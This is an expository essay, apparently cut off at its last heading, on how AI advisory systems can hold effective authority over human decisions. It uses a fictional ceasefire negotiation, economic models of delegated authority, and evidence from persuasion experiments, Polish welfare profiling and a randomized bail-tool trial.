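# Who decides when machines advise: distributed agency in high-stakes negotiation

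## What does it mean for a machine to advise and a person to decide?

An advisory system is software that supplies information, analysis, options, scores or drafts to a person who keeps the formal right to decide. Courts, welfare offices and armed forces use such systems, and professional negotiators and mediators have begun to. The person who decides may have read only what the software selected and chosen only among the options it listed. Some scholars therefore speak of distributed agency, the view that people and technical systems produce an action together, in differing degrees. Whether that description fits, and what it implies for control and responsibility, depends on which parts of the work the person and the software each did. This is hard to determine in negotiation, because a negotiator speaks for others, faces an opponent and seldom learns whether a different offer would have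 done better.

### A ceasefire case

The following case is fictional. A government is at war with an armed movement that holds a port and the road inland. The two sides have agreed to discuss a ceasefire through a mediator from a neutral country. The government's negotiator has a small team and an advisory system that runs on a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to summarise and write. The system summarises what the movement's representatives have said, in the talks and in public. It lists possible packages of terms and scores each from 0 to 100, combining an estimate of the chance that the movement will accept with priorities that the negotiator's ministry entered beforehand. Then it drafts the text of whichever package she picks. One evening it lists these:

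- **The port package:** a 30-day pause in the fighting around the port, so that aid ships can unload, with a hotline between commanders. Score: 58.
- **The withdrawal package:** a countrywide ceasefire in which both sides pull heavy weapons back from the front line under outside monitors. Score: 74.
- **The prisoner package:** an exchange of prisoners and joint demining of the road now, with ceasefire talks later. Score: 66.

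The negotiator reads for twenty minutes, picks the withdrawal package, changes two words in the draft and hands it to the mediator in the morning.

The UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs' *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022) lists hotlines, prisoner exchanges, demining and the disengagement of heavy weapons among the measures that build confidence between enemies. According to the guidance, a ceasefire text normally states its purpose, when and where it applies, which activities it prohibits and permits, and how compliance will be checked. Human specialists, such as the ceasefire support team at the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), already advise mediators and warring parties and help them draft these texts. The idea of giving some of this work to software is not new either. Hirblinger's *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)* (2022) surveyed the uses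 people then envisaged for AI in peacemaking, from forecasting outbreaks of violence to recommending the terms of peace agreements.

### Whom the negotiator speaks for

The negotiator represents a party, here the government, and her mandate is the set of instructions and limits within which she may make commitments on its behalf. Suppose her mandate allows her to offer to withdraw artillery by up to 25 kilometres but forbids any discussion of who will finally govern the port.

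The mandate rests on the party's reservation point, the worst deal it would still prefer to no deal. That point depends on what the party expects to happen if the talks fail. A government that expects to retake a port by spring will demand more than one that is running out of shells. The UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs notes that early ceasefire talks often take place while the parties are still weighing a settlement against pursuing a military solution.

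A zone of possible agreement exists when the two sides' reservation points leave room between them. In a simplified case where withdrawal distance is the only issue, the government would rather fight on than pull its guns back more than 25 kilometres, and the movement would rather fight on than accept less than 15. Any distance from 15 to 25 is then better for both than war, but the government prefers the low end and the movement the high end, and neither knows the other's limit. If the system's analysis leads the negotiator to believe the movement will refuse anything under 22, she may well open there and give away seven kilometres she could have kept. Nobody would notice the mistake, because both sides would sign and the deal would fall within her mandate.

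Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international bargaining as a game on two levels. Negotiators reach a tentative agreement at the first level, and each side's constituents discuss whether to ratify it at the second. He used "ratification" for any process at home that is needed to endorse or carry out the deal. This may be a formal vote, such as the two-thirds majority required for treaties in the US Senate, but it can also be quite informal. For example, ratification fails if labour unions withhold their cooperation from an austerity programme that their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. Constituents can only accept or reject the deal, because any amendment reopens the talks with the other side.

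A party's win-set, in Putnam's term, is the set of all agreements that would pass this test at home. If G is the government's win-set and M is the movement's, a deal is possible only if some agreement belongs to both, so that G ∩ M is not empty. This overlap plays roughly the same role for packages with many clauses, where no single number marks the limit, as the zone of possible agreement does for a single distance. It can be empty even while negotiators are making progress. Before the Falklands war, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but one capital or the other rejected each one.

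A negotiator's mandate can differ from the win-set. The mandate is what the cabinet told the negotiator, while the win-set is what the cabinet, the army and perhaps the public will accept once they see the text. UN guidance therefore advises mediators to ask whether each side's leaders have the authority to negotiate a ceasefire and effective command over their fighters. Officials can type a mandate into a software system, but a person or the software has to guess the win-set.

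The mediator represents neither side, and the UN guidance includes consent and impartiality among the principles for the role. Hirblinger writes that mediators commonly act as information brokers, who build trust and reduce uncertainty by telling each party things it would not otherwise know or believe. He argues that wars and peace processes now generate too much data for mediators to keep doing this unaided. Mediators as well as parties may therefore use advisory systems, and the output of a mediator's system can shape what both sides believe.

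### Formal and effective authority

On paper, the negotiator chose the withdrawal package, subject to her cabinet's approval, but it is unclear who actually controlled the choice. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Here, "effective authority" means real authority, or actual control over which option is chosen, whoever holds the right to choose it. In firms, different people often hold the two kinds of authority. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives in turn often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

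In Aghion and Tirole's formal model, a superior and her subordinate each choose how much effort to spend on learning about possible projects. The superior can always reverse the subordinate's proposal, but she will refrain if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, because her own choice would probably be worse. When she is overloaded, she has less time to study each proposal, so she defers more often and ends up endorsing projects that she would have refused if she had been informed.

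In the ceasefire case, suppose the negotiator has studied all three packages, and some that the system left out, and would have picked withdrawal without any score. She then holds both formal and effective authority, and the advice merely matched her choice. Now suppose she picked withdrawal because its score of 74 was the highest and it was late. Effective authority has moved, at least in part, to the system and the officials who set its priorities. An observer in the room would see the same thing in both cases. The cabinet could be in a similar position a week later, with the formal right to reject a text it has had no time to read.

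Aghion and Tirole's definition of effective authority also applies to software, since it concerns only what controls the choice. Their explanation of how such authority arises may need changes. It assumes a subordinate whose proposals sometimes differ from what his superior would want because he has a career and preferences of his own. Software has no career, so the explanation would probably have to include the interests of the ministry officials and the software's maker.

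The term "distributed agency" needs similar care. Hirblinger proposes that researchers study how agency is distributed in networks of mediators and machines. He draws on a thin notion of agency from Bryson and Theodorou, under which a machine has agency if it uses computation to act on what it perceives. Many simple devices would qualify. Calling the system an agent in this sense implies nothing about intentions or blame. Someone who prefers to call it an instrument, like a map, and the negotiator the only agent, could accept all the same facts about that evening. Both sides would still have to settle how much the negotiator's choice would have changed had the output been different, which is a question about control that calling the system an agent or an instrument does not answer.

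### Which part of the work the machine does

"The system advises" can refer to several kinds of help. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions that can be automated into four classes: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an option and acting. Each class can have a different level of automation, from wholly manual to wholly automatic. The ceasefire system has a role in all four.

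| Stage | What the system does | What the negotiator does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collects the movement's statements from transcripts, broadcasts and online posts | Adds what she heard in the corridor |
| Analysing it | Summarises the statements and estimates what the movement would accept | Compares the summary with her own impression |
| Selecting an option | Lists three packages and scores them | Picks one |
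| Acting | Drafts the text | Edits it and hands it to the mediator |

The formal right to decide belongs to the last two rows. A ministry could fully automate the first two and still truthfully say that a human takes every decision. Yet the damaging error about 22 kilometres arose in the second row. In the third, the person already has less control than it appears, since someone tired and working at night is unlikely to pick a package that the system never listed. Drafting falls between selection and action. The system sends nothing, but with only two words changed, it has written nearly all the text the other side reads.

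Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. The negotiator who used to read transcripts now checks summaries, which is a different and perhaps duller skill. The four-stage scheme does not reliably predict how well people will perform under a given arrangement, so it is safer to use it to describe a system than to forecast the system's effect on its user. After twenty years of realistic simulator studies of people running complex industrial processes, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that models of this family had shown little utility in predicting performance.

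### Adviser, coach and delegate

Advising and deciding can also be described by the order of moves. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compares three roles for an AI system in a bargaining experiment with human players. An adviser moves first by proposing an action, which the person may accept, change or refuse. With a coach, the person makes a plan first, and the system comments on it before she carries it out. A delegate acts on the person's behalf without her approval of each step, while she watches.

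The ceasefire system is an adviser. The ministry could make it a coach by having the negotiator write her own package first and then ask the system for criticism. The system might point out that her package has no monitor for the port. As a delegate, it would exchange offers directly with the movement's side on, say, the timetable for joint patrols, within limits she had set, and those limits would be a mandate in the full sense. The negotiator is herself a delegate of her government, so letting the system act for her would add a link to an existing chain of delegation.

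Commercial products already fill all three roles. Zhu and colleagues match the adviser to the ordinary chatbot that answers with a draft, the coach to study modes that make users reason first, and the delegate to agent products that carry out tasks on their own. One program can also change roles from one clause to the next. The labels describe a procedure and don't determine who has effective authority. An adviser whose proposals are always accepted unread has more control over the outcome than a delegate with a very narrow mandate.

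### Why negotiation is harder to judge than diagnosis

Most research on how people use AI advice concerns tasks such as diagnosis, credit scoring, forecasting and lie detection. Zhu and colleagues observe that each of these has a single true answer, which the person and the assistant are jointly trying to estimate. When software misreads a scan, for example, a biopsy may reveal the error. Bargaining usually has no such answer. In Zhu and colleagues' own game, three players trade coloured chips, and the researchers can measure how well they do because they assigned each player a private value for every colour. They use those values to compute the largest total gain that trading could have produced, then divide the players' actual gain by it. Governments bargaining over a port have no assigned values from which to compute such a score.

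Waiting to see what happens is of limited help in judging which package was better. If the two sides sign the withdrawal package and the ceasefire collapses after four months, the port package might have collapsed sooner, or it might have led to peace. The UN guidance draws on ceasefires from many countries but explicitly avoids classifying any peace process as a success or a failure, perhaps as much for diplomatic reasons as for methodological ones.

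Some of the system's output can be checked. Anyone with the transcript can compare the summary with it, and a prediction that the movement will accept a text turns out right or wrong within days of the offer. But the score of 74 combines a prediction like this with the ministry's priorities, so no later observation could show that 74 was the right number.

Negotiation also differs from medical diagnosis because the other side reacts to what it learns. In the chip game, every proposal and refusal reveals something about a player's private values, and the others adjust. In the ceasefire talks, once the movement has read the withdrawal text, it knows that the government is willing to move its guns, and the port package is no longer the same option it was the night before. The statements being analysed are also bargaining moves. Putnam explains that a negotiator whose constituents will accept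 few deals can get better terms. This gives each side a reason to exaggerate its troubles at home. Even an accurate summary of the movement's statements may therefore repeat a bluff and distort the estimate of what the movement will accept.

Finally, the record is mostly secret. Hirblinger relates an observer's account of the Iranian nuclear talks in Geneva, where precautions against leaks included removing all non-essential technical equipment from the room. Opening the archives would not fully solve this problem, because parties often leave their core positions unspoken. The negotiator in the ceasefire case will probably never learn whether the movement would have settled for 15 kilometres, and a researcher who later studies the case probably won't be able to tell whether the system gave her good advice.

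## How can an adviser without authority settle the outcome?

In the ceasefire case, the negotiator may reject every package on the list, and the system cannot overrule her, but it can still influence which text reaches the mediator. It selects what she reads, sorts the two sides' positions into categories, draws up the shortlist, gives her the first number and writes the first draft. It also affects how fast she has to work. It can argue for a package, and its recorded score can make choosing a different one awkward to defend. Most of these routes work because she cannot examine everything herself. Aghion and Tirole express this problem in a short formula.

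### Knowing less than the adviser

In their model, the person with formal authority learns which option is best for her with probability E, and the adviser learns which option he prefers with probability e. If she has learned her best option, she chooses it whatever he proposes. If only he has learned his, she accepts his proposal. The adviser's proposal therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e.

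Suppose the negotiator studies hard enough that E = 0.6, while the software is mediocre and e = 0.5. Its proposal then settles the matter with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The ministry then installs a much better version, with e = 0.95. The negotiator finds its proposals reliable and spends fewer evenings on the transcripts, so E falls to 0.2. The probability rises to 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, although nobody has changed her mandate or her right to decide. If she had kept E at 0.6, the probability would have risen only to 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, so half of the 0.76 comes from her reduced effort.

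She has a good reason to study less. Let B be the value to her of the best option, and let α, the congruence of interests, be the average share of B she gets when she adopts the adviser's favourite. She can expect αeB without studying, so finding the best option herself gains her only (1 − αe)B. If α = 0.8, that gain is 0.60B with the old software and 0.24B with the new.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to an AI that learns without effort. In their version, the human makes less effort as the AI improves, even when the human keeps the right to decide, a danger they describe as falling "asleep at the wheel". With the simple cost of effort from their example, and again with α = 0.8, the human's chance of finding the best option drops from 0.60 to 0.24, close to the fall assumed above. This is a theoretical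 prediction and does not show how much less a real negotiator would read with a war at stake.

### What could count as a machine's interests

A figure of 0.76 is harmless if the system and the government favour the same option. If the government values the options as the negotiator does, its expected value as a share of B is E + (1 − E)eα, which is 0.6 + 0.20α with the old software and 0.2 + 0.76α with the new. The new software is better for the government only if α is above about 0.71. At α = 0.9 the expected value rises from 0.78 to 0.88, but at α = 0.5 it falls from 0.70 to 0.58. A negotiator who knew that α was only 0.5 would go back to her transcripts, so the risk is greatest when she overestimates α. Athey and colleagues likewise find that an organisation can sometimes do better with a less reliable AI than with the best one available, because its staff then make more effort.

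In software, the objectives of the people who design or configure it and the dispositions a language model acquires in training could take the place of a human subordinate's career and preferences.

*Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) examines an algorithm that can only make recommendations, but whose designer has a different objective from the person it advises. For example, a loan manager may be prejudiced against some applicants when the bank cares only about profit. An algorithm that has learned how the manager responds may be able to bring his decisions closer to what the bank wants. A ministry could do the same to its own negotiator. If she habitually subtracts ten points from any package that involves moving artillery, the software could add ten points beforehand. The cabinet has every right to instruct her, but an instruction would be part of her mandate, and she would know about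 it.

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) tested for trained dispositions. Vendors usually start from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and train it to follow instructions and respect values such as safety and honesty. Park gave four models 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, a food producer finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. It can keep producing and monitor the level, or stop and look for the source. Park put each dilemma to each model 50 times in neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, such as a threat of bankruptcy. He counted how often the majority answer moved away from the option closer to vendors' stated values, which in the food producer's case was stopping production.

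The base version of a small Llama model from Meta switched in 20 of the 30 cases where it had first favoured that option, and the further-trained version switched in 5 of 57. A small OpenAI model switched in 15 of 60, and a small Anthropic model in 1 of 60. Park also asked the two Llama versions to rank five groups with a stake in a company's decisions. The base version put shareholders first in 69% of answers and customers first in 8%. The further-trained version put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%.

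The Llama versions differ partly because the base model had hardly favoured one option over the other, so a light push could tip it. A model's not changing its choice can also be right, as it probably is with contaminated food. For the negotiator, it matters most who can change such a disposition. Her ministry can write instructions for the system and she can rephrase her questions, but if they use a commercial model, only the vendor can alter its training. If the model leans towards long, closely monitored ceasefires, or recommends force more readily than another vendor's model would, the ministry's instructions might correct only part of that tendency.

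### What she reads, and under which headings

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that an actor that controls which evidence and alternatives people see can shape a decision without any right to approve it. Suppose the transcripts in the ceasefire case run to 400 pages and the system's summary to three. One of the movement's commanders remarked in passing that his men would accept monitors from a neighbouring country, and the summary omits it. The negotiator cannot weigh the remark and has no way of knowing that it is missing, so she could study the three pages carefully and wrongly believe that she is well informed. Her situation falls outside Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a superior always knows whether she has found her answer.

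Omissions of this kind may follow a pattern. Hirblinger points out that automated analysis directs attention to what software can read, such as the sentiment of a text, while much of the vital exchange in peace talks happens off the record. A summary of public statements would therefore overemphasize speeches that leaders make for their supporters. *Cognitive Reapportionment and the Art of Letting Go* (Konsynski, Kathuria and Karhade, 2024) adds that people who used search engines still had to work through the results, whereas generative AI "lectures to a conclusion" and leaves them rather passive. The paper did not measure this effect, but it seems plausible for someone with twenty minutes to read.

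Before software can compare positions, someone has to decide what the positions are about. Hirblinger describes a project in which data scientists and legal anthropologists worked with the team of the UN envoy for Yemen on notes from the team's meetings with the parties. The envoy's team named the main topics. The data scientists chose existing language tools and set their parameters, and one of these tools estimated how far apart the parties' positions were. The project team then interpreted the results together. A different list of topics would probably have produced different distances from the same notes.

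In the ceasefire case, a chart with a heading such as "control of the port" would place the two sides at opposite ends. If the system instead sorted the same statements under customs revenue, ship inspections and policing of the docks, the chart might show that they disagree only about the revenue. Both charts would look tidy to the negotiator, but the first would suggest leaving the port until later, and the second would suggest an early deal on inspections.

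Some categories, such as gender in Hirblinger's example, are missing because nobody collected the data. Figures on gender equality were rare before the UN Security Council adopted its resolution on women, peace and security in 2000. A machine would therefore have struggled in 1988 to determine how war affected women's well-being, although women's experience of war mattered just as much then.

### The shortlist

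Suppose ten packages are feasible, and that with enough time the negotiator would rank them from 1, her favourite, to 10. The system shows her three. If it drew them at random, the best of the three would have an average rank of (10 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 2.75. This is because the three picks split the other seven packages into four groups along her ranking, averaging 1.75 packages each, and the first group contains the packages she prefers to all three. The best of the three would rank sixth or worse in only one draw out of twelve.

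Consider a negotiator who reads only the three packages that a system shortlists from ten. A system that favours her sixth choice can do much better than chance by showing it alongside her eighth and tenth. She compares the three and picks the sixth. She has chosen freely, since nobody pressed her and she may even have ignored the system's scores. If the system's ranking matches hers, the shortlist contains her first choice and she loses nothing by reading only three packages. The same free choice among three can therefore give her anything from her first preference to her eighth, depending on who compiled the list and how.

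Shortlists can also fail when interests are perfectly aligned. Hirblinger observes that an algorithm trained on past peace agreements could recommend the most suitable of the power-sharing provisions already tried, but not a new one. A negotiator whose first choice has no precedent would not find it on the list. He was writing before today's large language models, which can combine old clauses in new ways, so the limit is probably looser now, although these models still learn from existing texts.

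She could ask to see the other seven packages, but comparing ten properly takes longer than comparing three, and the shortlist was meant partly to save time.

### First numbers and first drafts

Psychologists call the pull of a first number on later estimates "anchoring". On her own, the negotiator might have guessed that the movement would accept a withdrawal of 17 kilometres. The system's estimate is 22. She distrusts it, lowers it to 20 and feels that she has corrected the machine. The movement would have settled for 15, so she offers five kilometres more than necessary, rather than the two extra she would have offered based on her own guess.

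*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports an experiment on a related task, in which people assessed risks with an algorithm's help. When they received advice every time, the features that distinguished their judgements from the algorithm's almost completely disappeared. More of those features remained when they received advice in only about a third of cases. Imitating good advice can make people more accurate. But if a negotiator imitates the software, a ministry that believes it is getting two opinions may be getting little more than one.

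The designer also controls when the system gives advice. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) presents a formal model in which the designer can influence the decision only through the recommendation. In that model, the system can also give no recommendation, which forces the person to make an active choice. If the ceasefire system had listed the packages without scores, the negotiator would have had to judge for herself which was best.

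A draft has a similar influence, for a different reason. Aghion and Tirole discuss an arrangement in which a subordinate starts a project without prior approval and his superior can stop it later, at some loss. She stops it only when the project is bad enough to justify that loss. Wording in a draft likewise stands until someone asks to change it, and every request takes time and may require a concession in return.

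Suppose the withdrawal draft has ten clauses that are each 1 point worse for the government, on some common scale, than they need to be, and that the government would lose 2 points by reopening any one of them. One clause might start the withdrawal period at signature rather than when the monitors arrive. No single clause is worth reopening, so all ten stand and the government loses 10 points in a text that its negotiator has read and approved. The movement's team amends the same draft, so if the draft does not mention who will clear the mines from the road, both sides may sign without having discussed it.

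### The pace of the talks

A negotiator who sees three packages in the evening and has to answer by morning will check less than one who has a week. Aghion and Tirole derive this from a version of their model in which the superior investigates only after the proposal arrives, and each day of delay reduces its value to her. She keeps checking as long as the chance of finding something better is worth the wait. She stops and approves the project earlier if it will become obsolete sooner, and if congruence is high enough she approves it without checking at all. They give the examples of company directors and outside examiners of a doctoral thesis, who usually have to approve if they get involved only when the documents arrive.

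Software can shorten the time negotiators have to respond, even if no one intends it. Because the system can produce a counter-draft within a minute of the movement's reply, the mediator and the ministry may come to expect same-day answers and to see a negotiator who asks for two days as obstructive.

Aghion and Tirole also consider a subordinate who delays his proposal so that his superior has no time to overrule it. The delay might make her suspicious, since he has less reason to delay a proposal that suits them both. People advised by software that always answers at once don't get this warning.

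### Arguing for a package

If the negotiator hesitates, she can ask the system why it rates the withdrawal package highest, and it will give her reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, that measured how persuasive AI can be in such exchanges.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, then rated it again. The median discussion lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how many percentage points each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further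 the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence,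 and the AI by about 21 pence.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims moved opinion further. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

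It is unclear how far this applies to professionals who ask for advice. The participants were online volunteers with little at stake, whereas the negotiator knows the conflict, has colleagues to consult and will have to live with the result. Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed the AI to persuade, while her ministry has asked only for analysis. Knowledge did offer some protection, as the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew relatively more. The difference is small, but even a well-informed participant is very different from a career diplomat. The researchers also did not test professional negotiators as persuaders or any face-to-face conversation.

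The mechanism applies to negotiations more readily than the numbers do. If a negotiator raises one doubt at midnight and the system answers with thirty reasons, she can't check them all by morning. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that would be little help to a negotiator who hands over the text the next day.

### The cost of saying no

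A recommendation can prevail even if the negotiator disagrees with it. Suppose the system scores the withdrawal package at 74 and the port package at 58, and both scores are on file. The negotiator prefers the port package. She thinks the ceasefire has a 40% chance of failing under that package and a 50% chance under withdrawal. If it fails, she expects 4 units of blame if she followed the higher score and 10 if she departed from it. Her expected blame is therefore 0.5 × 4 = 2 for following and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for departing. If she cares enough about her career, she will submit the package that she believes is more likely to fail. The port package would carry no more expected blame than withdrawal only if she put its chance of failure at 20% or lower.

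In this example the system's influence comes from the way the ministry assigns blame. If officials had to justify following a score in as much detail as departing from it, the difference in risk between the two choices would shrink. In some ministries following the score might even become the riskier choice, because a diplomat who let software choose a ceasefire would look foolish. Judges may face a similar risk of blame when they release a defendant against the advice of a risk score.

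According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and genuinely override the recommendation. The negotiator can do the first two if she has time. Whether she can genuinely override the recommendation depends partly on what would happen to her if she did.

### What human aides could already do

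Human aides have long had most of this power. Aghion and Tirole note that a country's president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. An ambassador's staff select the cables she reads and write her briefs and drafts. Experienced officials know this and may discount what they receive, whether it comes from people or machines. Someone who has spent twenty years negotiating with armed movements is unlikely to give up her own judgement because a program displays the number 74.

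This objection is fairly strong against first numbers and arguments, which the negotiator can see and discount. It is weaker against selection, categories and shortlists. Even if she halves the weight of everything the system shows her, she still has not seen the commander's remark or the package that the system left out.

Software also differs from aides in how widely a single error can spread. Suppose six aides read the transcripts separately, and each has a 20% chance of overlooking the commander's remark. If their mistakes are independent, all six will miss it about once in 16,000 times. If they all rely instead on one summary from a system with the same 20% chance of overlooking the remark, all six will miss it 20% of the time. The ministry may also use that system in its other negotiations, so a bias from its training or settings would recur in each one, whereas the biases of individual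 aides would tend to cancel out.

The movement and the mediator may also be using the same vendor's model. This could help them settle quickly if both systems estimate the likely withdrawal distance at about 20 kilometres. But if the estimate is wrong, nobody at the table has an independent one to check it against. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that when both sides in a contest of persuasion have the most capable systems, power could pass to the suppliers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. They do not report a case of this.

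Finally, software is harder to question than a human aide. The negotiator can ask an aide why he left out the commander's remark, and she probably knows his background and what he hopes to do next. If she asks the system, she gets more text from the same model, which may not describe what produced the omission. Park adds that outsiders cannot work out from vendors' published training details what limits the vendors have built in. But a ministry can test software in ways that would not work on an aide, who would remember his first answer. It can submit the same transcripts fifty times with slightly different wording and see whether the recommendation changes.

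## How can one tell who effectively decided?

The ministry's file on the ceasefire talks does not show whether the negotiator chose the withdrawal package on its merits or because of its score. Settling that requires knowing what she would have done with different advice, or with none. Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision on the same evening both with and without the system, so every measure of effective authority needs a substitute for the missing observation. The substitute may be her own earlier estimate, a similar case in which the software gave no advice, or the months before the ministry bought it.

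### Weight of advice

In laboratory experiments on advice, a participant typically makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose an official estimates that disarming the movement's fighters will cost 100 million dollars. The system's estimate is 140 million, and she settles on 130 million. Her weight of advice is (130 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.75. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely.

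The formula is accurate only if the system has not already influenced the first estimate. If the official had read a briefing by the same system that morning, and it had already moved her from 80 to 100, the true figure would be (130 − 80) / (140 − 80) = 0.83. The system would have moved her by 50 million, of which the formula captures only 30 million. If the briefing had moved her all the way to 140 before she gave her first estimate, the formula would divide zero by zero and give no answer, even though her estimate came entirely from the system.

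The ceasefire negotiator moved from 17 kilometres to 20 after seeing the system's 22, so her weight of advice was (20 − 17) / (22 − 17) = 0.6. But this calculation requires her first estimate, the 17, which she never wrote down. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, a first estimate is available when the system acts as a coach but not when it acts as an adviser.

An average weight can also mislead. If half of a ministry's negotiators ignore the system and the other half copy it, the mean weight is 0.5, which describes none of them. When the advice is close to the first estimate, small changes produce strange values, such as a weight of 2 for someone who moves from 21 to 23 after advice of 22. The formula also needs numbers on a common scale. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure how far a conversation moved people's opinions, but an argument has no position on that scale, so no weight can be computed.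 A choice among three packages has no such position either.

Giving advice a high weight can be correct. If two estimates have independent errors and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of s² / (s² + a²), where s is the typical size of the person's error and a is the typical size of the adviser's. A negotiator who is usually wrong by 6 kilometres, with a system that is usually wrong by 3, should use a weight of 36 / (36 + 9) = 0.8, so her weight of 0.6 would be too low. If the system's error were also 6, the right weight would be 0.5 and hers would be slightly too high.

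Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine that is more accurate than one's own judgement, often after seeing it make a mistake. The weight a negotiator gives the advice is not enough to diagnose either error, because both depend on how good the advice was, which is usually unknown in a negotiation.

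### Overrides in Polish job centres

For choices that are not numbers, the simplest measure is the override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that people did not follow. An office can calculate it from its own records, but the rate is hard to interpret, as a welfare system in Poland shows.

Polish job centres used an automated system to sort unemployed people into categories between 2014 and 2019, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and rights. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, each person's answers to a set of questions produced a score. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 predetermined answers. The score placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. *Changing social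 citizenship through information technology* adds that people classified as lacking "employment potential", roughly a third of the total, lost access to most employment programmes and could not appeal against the result.

A low override rate may show mainly how much trouble an override causes, rather than how much clerks trust the system. HIIG notes that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. An official evaluation reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* found that 44% of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. An override rate can also miss resistance, because a clerk who disliked a likely result might steer the interview towards a different one of the 22 answers, and the record would show no disagreement.

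Even where overriding is easy, negotiators can agree with a recommendation without deferring to it, which would mean adopting it because it was given. Suppose one ministry's negotiators choose the system's top package in 95% of cases, but would have chosen the same package unaided in 90%. The advice changed only about 5 decisions in 100. In a second ministry, agreement is 70% but would have been 30% without the system. Its negotiators look more independent, but the advice changed about 40 decisions in 100.

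Let A be the agreement rate with advice and U the rate at which people would have agreed without it. Then A − U is the net share of all decisions that moved towards the system, and (A − U) / (1 − U) is the net share of potential disagreements that disappeared. The second measure is 0.05 / 0.10 = 50% for the first ministry and 0.40 / 0.70 = 57% for the second. The first ministry's 95% agreement rate is therefore little evidence of deference in ordinary cases, but in the few cases where its negotiators would have disagreed, they gave way half the time. Both measures are net, so they are too low if some people move away from the advice because it came from a machine.

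The difficulty is finding U, and researchers who study courts have had more success with this than anyone studying diplomats.

### Giving a judge advice at random

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers found U by withholding the advice at random. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool that uses age and criminal history, rates the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then converts the scores into a recommendation. The researchers computed the recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it only in randomly selected cases.

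Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Their counts give the following rates of agreement:

| The tool recommended | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
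| Either | 659 of 943 (70%) | 716 of 948 (76%) |

The judge agreed with the tool in 70% of cases without having seen its recommendation. Seeing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), to roughly three cases in four, and removed just under a fifth of the potential disagreements. The agreement rate with the tool would therefore overstate its influence if read alone. The share of people who had to post cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the tool and 25.6% with it. The advice did change who had to pay, which a comparison of overall bail rates would have missed.

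An average can also hide opposite effects within a group. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, found that the tool had little overall effect. But it also found suggestive evidence that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men the tool rated as risky.

The trial may understate deference because the same judge decided with and without the tool. A judge who sees its recommendations in hundreds of cases may learn roughly how it works and apply the same reasoning when it is absent. The 70% would then already include some of the tool's influence, like the official's estimate after the morning briefing, and the true effect would be larger than 5.6 points.

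#### Did the change make the decisions better?

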